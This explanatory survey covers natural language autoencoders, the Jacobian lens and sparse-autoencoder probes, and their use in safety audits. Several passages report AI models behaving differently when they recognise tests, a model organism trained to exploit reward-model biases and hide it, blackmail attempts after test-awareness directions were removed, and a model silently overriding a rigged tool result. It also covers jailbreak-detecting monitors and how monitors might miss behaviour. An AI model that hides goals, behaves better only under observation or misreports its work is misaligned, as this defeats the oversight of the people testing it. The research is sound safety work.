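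Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so a model can't learn to write one from correct examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead check whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description. The activation reconstructor takes only that description and produces a list of numbers, which should be close to the original activation.

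The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, scaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A small extra matrix turns the reconstructor's activation at the end of the text into the reconstruction.

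An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor both need preliminary training. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would probably be using there to predict the next token. They trained the verbalizer to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Claude saw only the text, so the lists are educated guesses about what a model computes.

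After that, reinforcement learning repeats these steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the software copies a batch of activations $h$ from one layer.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector $\hat{h}$, and the software computes the squared error $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$.
4. An update to the verbalizer makes descriptions with a low error more likely, relative to the other descriptions of the same activation.
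5. An update to the reconstructor moves its vectors closer to the originals.

If three descriptions of one activation lead to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start version, but nothing rewards a description for being true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving.

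The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU used for SAEs, so a perfect NLA scores 1. The warm start reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes longer than the last.

### What the descriptions suggested about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 was answering English questions in other languages. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers then suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

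In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model detected the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

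Researchers can also edit a description to change what the model writes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

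This test has a weakness, since adding a "mouse" vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, while the user asks for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name odd numbers as the answer. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface, so outsiders can't check even the original behaviour.

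### Signs that the model recognises a test

A safety test is a poor guide to real use if a model behaves better whenever it recognises the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial, but they could also represent it as a test without writing that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. From each transcript they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions was judged to refer to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97% of them.

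In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic reported that the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

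The paper's summary is more cautious. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat this 4% as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Because 5% is barely above a noise level estimated from two flagged transcripts, most of the evidence comes from the sets with higher rates, like 16% and 26%.

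Nobody can look up what a model "really" believes. The researchers instead changed the situation in ways that ought to raise or lower test awareness:

| Change | Effect on the NLA-based rate |
|---|---|
| Steer the model towards or away from a "this is a test" direction | Rose or fell as expected on all six sets of tests |
| Rewrite the prompts to look like real requests | Equal or lower on all eleven sets, though several differences were within noise |

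These checks make it likely that the method picks up something related to test awareness. But the rate isn't an estimate of how often the model recognises a test, because the rule of one positive in 50 tokens is arbitrary and sampling more tokens would raise the rate. The method also misses clear cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely landed on the passage where the model mentioned a test. Even tokens right next to such a passage didn't produce descriptions of a test.

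The judge also counted descriptions that identified a benchmark by its format, such as one that called a task consistent with the "swebench task format". For a capability benchmark, that may mean only that the model had seen similar problems in training. This is less worrying than a model recognising a safety test and behaving better because of it, so the two shouldn't be combined in one figure.

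### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a model organism built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score responses during training. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model organism to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the reason behind all the odd behaviour, not just examples of it.

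According to Anthropic's announcement, the agent, without access to the training data, succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. An SAE, the main comparison, helped the agent find single biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent got the model to show a quirk, read the NLA's descriptions along the response, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models.

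The NLA clearly helped, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The comparison with the SAE was also slightly uneven. The researchers trained both tools on general text that did not include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model organism, which had already learned their contents. This advantage is fair, since an auditor could start an NLA from any model whose weights they hold. A change to the grading may also have favoured the NLA. The researchers found that the earlier rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this.

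When the agent could search the text from the model's first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs are therefore most useful to people who have a model's weights but not its training data, such as anyone studying Gemma or gpt-oss.

The choice of layer matters too. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. Others, trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.

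### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make the words true

NLA descriptions can include details that are not in the text. At the end of the carrot line, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check every claim in the descriptions against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. The false details were still usually related to the subject. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

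The training method helps explain such errors. If an activation represents Korean court history in general, a description that names a specific Korean king may help the reconstructor produce a vector in the right area, even if the text never mentions that king. If it does, the error falls and training rewards the verbalizer for a false statement. Consistent with this, deleting false claims related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but the differences were too noisy to tell true claims from false ones in a single description.

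The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training while FVE rose, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that individual statements are more trustworthy. Repetition is a better guide, because claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and then try to confirm them by another method.

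A more serious worry is that the two parts could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that the reconstructor can use but no human reader would guess. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording, but FVE dropped only slightly. This counts against such a code but doesn't rule out one that survives translation, such as always mentioning a certain king to signal a certain topic.

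All of these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Safety researchers care most about statements about a model's intentions or suspicions, and there is nothing comparable to check those against. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might build a plausible story around a hint in the activation, adding a motive that the target model never computed. An SAE has less room to do this because it only adds up fixed directions, and people usually supply the story when they interpret its latents.

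### The released NLAs and what they cost

Anthropic released the training code along with finished NLAs for open models. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the account kitft, in *NLA Models*, offers them for four:

| Model | Layer that the NLA reads | Hosted on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | no |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | no |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | yes |

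All four NLAs read activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which the NLAs for the model organism failed to mention reward models. The best layer may well differ between models, but researchers who use these NLAs for auditing have only one layer to look at. Half of the activations used for the reinforcement learning came from chats, a much larger share than for the Claude NLAs.

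Visitors to Neuronpedia can write both sides of a conversation, then pick a token and read its description. Researchers can run larger experiments through a programming interface. The site also has a request for help creating the first reliable benchmarks for NLAs that developers can't easily game.

A well-funded group can afford to train a new natural language autoencoder. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That time doesn't include the warm start. At least one outside developer, ceselder, has trained one at this scale. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that FVE rose from 53% to about 78% in 800 steps.

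Running an NLA is the bigger obstacle because each activation requires generating about 500 tokens of text. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full. Records of AI agents at work are often that long, so users have to decide in advance which parts to examine.

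### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

The J-lens identifies which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later in the text, if an activation were slightly stronger in some direction. This approach is simpler and doesn't need a second language model.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final vector at token $t'$ shifts by approximately

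$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendencies with whatever that prompt requires. If the prompt asks for a number of legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely. In most other texts about spiders it does nothing of the kind, but it does tend to make the word "spider" more likely somewhere. Averaging over many prompts should therefore remove most of the first effect and keep the second:

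$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, the software multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's normal final step, a rescaling followed by the output matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

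An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle-layer activation. This is the same as setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, as if every layer stored concepts in the same directions, and it can produce the wrong word. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The output matrix scores "spider" by the first number and "the" by the second, but the middle layer stores the spider concept in the second. For the activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 3, so "the" ranks first. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and "spider" ranks first.

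*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-lens and the logit lens on six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept more reliably on all six, by a modest margin on two and a large margin on four. On a question whose hidden step was Mars and whose answer was red, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the logit lens showed meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the model. Both lenses produce mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they agree closely in later layers. The paper's researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it requires no fitting.

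A third method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token best of the three, but for that reason it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. The J-lens predicts the next token worst, but this matters little to someone who wants to see those steps.

For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass through the model for every number in the residual stream. For gpt-oss, with its 2,880 numbers, that would be 2,880 passes per prompt, though a computer can run many at once. Anthropic fitted its lenses on a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on ten sequences beat the logit and tuned lenses. Once the lens is fitted, each readout takes little more computation than a matrix multiplication. Anthropic released code for fitting and applying the lens, along with the prompts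 from its experiments, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for open models.

### From webs to eight legs

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, and the model then answers 8. To test whether "spider" plays a part in the answer, Gurnee and colleagues changed the word and let the model continue.

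Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction in the residual stream. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest alone. If the amounts are 5 and 1, for example, the new activation is

$$h' = h - 4\,v_{\mathrm{spider}} + 4\,v_{\mathrm{ant}}$$

After this swap, the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, swapping the hidden step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

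The swap could have worked simply because the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", so that removing "spider" also removed some of the answer. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the hidden step with direct swaps of the answer. If the overlap were responsible, both should work at the same layers, but swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier. The model apparently identifies the spider first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

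### The part of an activation that the lens covers

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. But only about 25 seem to be meaningfully active at once. The share of the variance in activations that these explain, beyond what random directions would, varies by layer but never exceeds 10%, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

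This small share disproportionately affects what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 silently choose, say, a sport, and then tried to change the choice. They split each concept's vector into the part that a few J-lens directions could express, typically 6% or 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

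Other abilities barely depend on it. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Other parts of the activations clearly still encoded that the text was Spanish, and the model used that information for a well-practised task. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might work the same way and never appear in the list of words. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on the J-lens alone for monitoring.

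Because the lens shows only single tokens, it can break up a concept. In the blackmail scenario, it shows "black" where the relevant concept is blackmail, and it splits "prompt injection", an attack through text that the model reads, into two words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how its items relate. The word "fake" may mean that the model treats a document as fake, or that it is about to fake a result.

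Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions of the J-lens. A "template lens" finds a direction for each word by averaging the model's activations just before that word would appear. It covers about 12,700 common words, including those that span several tokens. It recovers long words much better but sometimes jumps to the answer, as the tuned lens does. An "oracle lens" trains a model to propose whole phrases. In the blackmail scenario it produced "expose his affair and", which is far more informative than "black". But it requires training two extra models, so it loses most of the J-lens's advantage in compute.

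### Checking one tool against the other

The J-lens offers a partial check on the NLA results about test awareness. Gurnee and colleagues took transcripts of Opus 4.6 in which the NLA method had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions, and scored the activations by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. The score separated flagged positions from a sample of unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. It also moved in the expected direction when they steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. The agreement is reassuring because a word list leaves much less room for fabrication than a written explanation does, although both methods read the same model's activations and could share errors.

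The researchers also tested whether this recognition affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the scenario. When they removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

Anthropic invited outside experts, most of them consciousness researchers, to comment on the J-lens work. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, assessed the lens as a practical tool and reproduced some of the findings on an open model. Nanda is cautious about the blackmail result because removing those directions may only stop the model from writing words like "fake", which would itself be likely to change the rest of the response. Nanda rates the J-lens as about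 as useful as SAEs and easier to use, but considers it good for suggesting explanations and weaker for confirming them, and thinks researchers need more data on how often it gives false positives.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave an AI agent J-lens readouts and had it judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts from the NLA paper. On four of the transcripts, it scored about as well as an agent given NLA descriptions. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against the other agent's 10.0 on the even-number experiment, and 6.0 against 9.9 on a transcript where the model switched to Russian. However, the answer key came from the NLA paper's findings, which gives the NLA an advantage.

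In the Russian transcript, for example, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, according to the NLA, before the word "vodka" gave the first cultural hint. The J-lens showed no words connected with Russia there, and the agent lost points for saying so. The lens may have missed a representation that doesn't match any single word, or the NLA may have invented it. The faulty training data explains why the model switched languages, but it doesn't show what the model represented before it reached "vodka".

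## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods, and why did labs shift away from them?

Training a full suite of SAEs takes the computing power of a large lab. A probe needs only the model's weights and some labelled examples, and takes little compute to train. SAEs are worth the extra compute only if they do something that probes and other simple methods can't, or do it better. The Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope tested this on its own SAEs and published mostly negative results in March 2025.

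### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the practical task of deciding from a model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts and four kinds of jailbreak. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets and two new jailbreaks.

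They expected SAEs to help with the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can latch onto accidental patterns in the training data. A sparse probe may use only $k$ latents:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x), \qquad |S| = k$$

One way to choose the set $S$ is to take the latents whose average value differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. If a few latents stood for the right concepts, a probe built on them should also work on new jailbreaks.

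The opposite happened. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. They think other causes probably contribute. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the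 accidental patterns may have latents of their own, in which case limiting the number of latents would not help exclude them.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the AUC figures leave out their help in finding flaws in the training data. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

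### Other classification tests

Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, using 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

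The accuracy figures that Delisle and Tan report for Gemma 2, averaged over four classification tasks, give an idea of the size of the gap:

| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 selected latent | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| 20 selected latents | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| 100 selected latents | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 20 random active latents | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Full activation | 86.0% | 86.4% |

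Twenty well-chosen latents hold most of the information the classifier needs, which is impressive for a dictionary not designed for these tasks. People can also read these latents. But the classifier is more accurate when it uses the full activation, which doesn't require an SAE.

Some studies do favour SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, according to Smith and colleagues. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt,

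$$z_i = \max_t f_i(x_t),$$

so that one dangerous phrase in a long text could still trigger the classifier. A probe that reads only the last token might miss it. Kantamneni and Engels found that this advantage shrinks when the rival is a probe with attention, which learns for itself which tokens to use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the positive and negative studies also differ in their classifiers, selected latents and baselines, so they need not contradict each other.

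A recent test with Gemma Scope 2 had a mixed result. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that label the topic of every token while Gemma 3 1B or 4B writes a reply. The monitors are small neural networks trained to track changes of topic in 10,000 conversations, which another model wrote about seven business topics, such as legal and financial questions. Each monitor took as input 150 latents from each of Gemma's last ten layers, or 1,500 numbers per token. The monitors also worked on text that Gemma wrote itself. When the researchers inserted off-topic remarks or reordered sections, the monitors lost at most 5 points of F1, an accuracy score out of 100.

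Monitors that read the raw activations could match this performance, but only at several times the size. The smaller size helps anyone who has to run a monitor all day, but it may come more from compression than from interpretability. The residual stream of the 4B model has 2,560 numbers per layer, so the raw monitors, which read ten layers, took in 25,600 numbers per token. The most informative comparison would be with a monitor that reads raw activations compressed by some other method to 1,500 numbers. If that monitor did equally well, the small size of the SAE monitors would have nothing to do with readable concepts.

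Mallagundla and Patel also cite the Japanese company Rakuten, where SAE probes trained on synthetic examples detected personal data in real traffic better than other kinds of probe did. The case for SAEs as classifiers is therefore weak but not hopeless. For someone who knows what to look for, an ordinary probe is the better starting point, and an SAE is worth trying if the probe performs poorly.

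### Steering a model

SAEs could also help change a model's behaviour. A researcher picks a latent whose label fits the target concept and steers along its direction. The simpler alternative is to run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in that concept and steer along the difference between their activations.

AxBench, a public benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for steering models and detecting concepts. Smith and colleagues count its steering results among the evidence against SAEs, and Mallagundla and Patel do the same with its detection results.

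Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from safety testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat plain steering here, and the best direction came from a single pair of prompts. Anyone with an open-weight model can compute such a direction by running the model twice, without an SAE.

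### High scores for random dictionaries

These comparisons don't settle whether the latents are at least a good description of what the model represents. SAEBench is supposed to help answer this, but higher scores don't always mean more useful SAEs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's classification tests, at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but was only marginally better on Kantamneni and Engels's 113 datasets. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels warn that reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to practical value.

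Automated interpretability scores have a more basic flaw. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which the online research review *Sparse Coding* lists among the main critiques of SAEs, finds that the scores are nearly the same for SAEs trained on normal language models and SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so a high score can't be evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. The scores are probably similar because even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time. An SAE can then find a latent for that word, and a language model can easily describe when the latent is active.

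Averaging the score over all latents makes this worse. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly every latent responds to one specific pair of words, while the small remainder reconstructs the activation. With 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, for example, 3,584 could handle the reconstruction and the other 97% could be trivial. The average score would be excellent even if the latents used for reconstruction were unreadable. The team recommends weighting each latent by how often it is active.

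Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but held parts of each one at or near random starting values. Some of these SAEs had a fixed random decoder, so the directions in the dictionary could not adapt to the model at all. The headline comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on the usual tests:

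| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "partly random" dictionaries could still move a long way towards real concepts during training, however. In the version that matched full training on interpretability, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction can do that and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By chance, that cosine would be around 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B. The results show that the tests are poor at distinguishing a rough dictionary from a good one, but they don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

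Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs that Gemma Scope 2 combines, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The task may be unrealistically hard, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap more than directions in a real model do. The bias towards common directions is still worrying for safety, since a model's representation of, say, deceiving its developer may rarely be active.

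### Finding what nobody thought to label

The best defence of SAEs is that most of these tests use them to act on known concepts, when they are better suited to discovering unknown ones. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) draws this distinction. If an auditor suspects that a model flatters its users, they can collect examples of flattery and train a probe. Without a specific suspicion, they have no labels to train with, but they can still look through the SAE's active latents for something odd.

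The question-mark latent is a small example of this. The Google DeepMind team had not planned to look for punctuation and doubts it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives larger examples. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, to extract a hidden goal from a model organism, and to discover that models plan ahead.

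Simpler methods sometimes lead to the same discoveries, though. Kantamneni and Engels also used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In one dataset, a latent predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own noisy labels. They got similar results with an ordinary probe by searching a large body of text for the passages it responded to most strongly. In the hidden-goal exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE. In AuditBench, an SAE helped to find only one hidden behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, and that was easier to find with tools that only generate text.

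Each of these alternatives requires something that SAEs don't. The probe needs a labelled dataset, even if the labels concern something other than the hidden fault. The search needs the training data, which outsiders don't have for Gemma or gpt-oss. Generated text reveals a flaw only if the model shows it in writing. SAEs therefore remain a reasonable choice for an outsider who has a model's weights and no particular fault in mind. Natural language autoencoders now compete directly with SAEs in this situation, and they did better than an SAE at finding the motive behind a set of planted quirks.

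The random-dictionary results also limit how much researchers can trust such a discovery. A latent with a convincing label may reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Researchers should test the label another way before believing it, for example by using it to predict which change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour.

### Why two labs changed direction

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of a wider pattern of results rather than one failed experiment. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, while the clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks where they beat simple methods. It also speculated that the field as a whole had over-invested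 in fundamental SAE research.

By December 2025 the team had turned this into a general approach. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and later judged that it had learned little from those numbers about whether SAEs were useful. Under the new approach, researchers start from a practical problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and pick a version of it they can measure today. They first try the simplest methods, which are prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop something new only if those fail.

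This approach depends partly on timing. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, because advanced AI may arrive that soon. It still considers fully reverse-engineering a model one reasonable bet among several. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly for decades could accept every test result in this section and still work on dictionaries.

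Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change later. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on explaining models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year its priorities had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while turning activations into text looks more tractable. There is also more immediate demand for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may catch less. The team now works on monitors and investigates real incidents.

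Both teams shifted away from SAEs, but for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind shifted after SAEs lost direct comparisons with simpler methods. Anthropic mostly cites what safety work now requires, without passing overall judgment on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still included a new variant from the Fellows Program, the turn-averaged SAE.

Not everyone accepts that full explanation is out of reach. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) published a set of tiny models that researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center had been trying to understand completely. The largest one they believe they more or less understand has 32 weights, and they have not yet managed to understand one with 432. Hilton concludes that the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones, though the same results could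 also be used to argue for the labs' change of course.

Cammarata, in the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is more optimistic and has even less need for SAEs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative values as separate units and estimated that about 90% of these units have one main job. Only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated OpenAI project found about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata calls the idea that networks are already clean a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

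### Tools that a lab has stopped developing

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest public set of SAEs yet. In the announcement, the team said it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hoped the suite would still be useful to the community.

Gemma Scope 2 adopted two techniques from the research that had discouraged the team about SAEs. Smith and colleagues had tried several ways to make SAEs for chat models and found that training an existing SAE further on conversations worked about as well as anything else they tried. They had also tested a penalty on latents that are active too often.

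The decision to stop investing also depended on what else a lab's staff could do with the year that more SAE research would take. An outsider who downloads a finished dictionary needs only time and a modest amount of computing, so even an occasional useful hint can justify using it. The same outsider would have much less reason to spend a year's budget on training SAEs for a new model, and anyone who wants a detector for a known behaviour can skip SAEs altogether.

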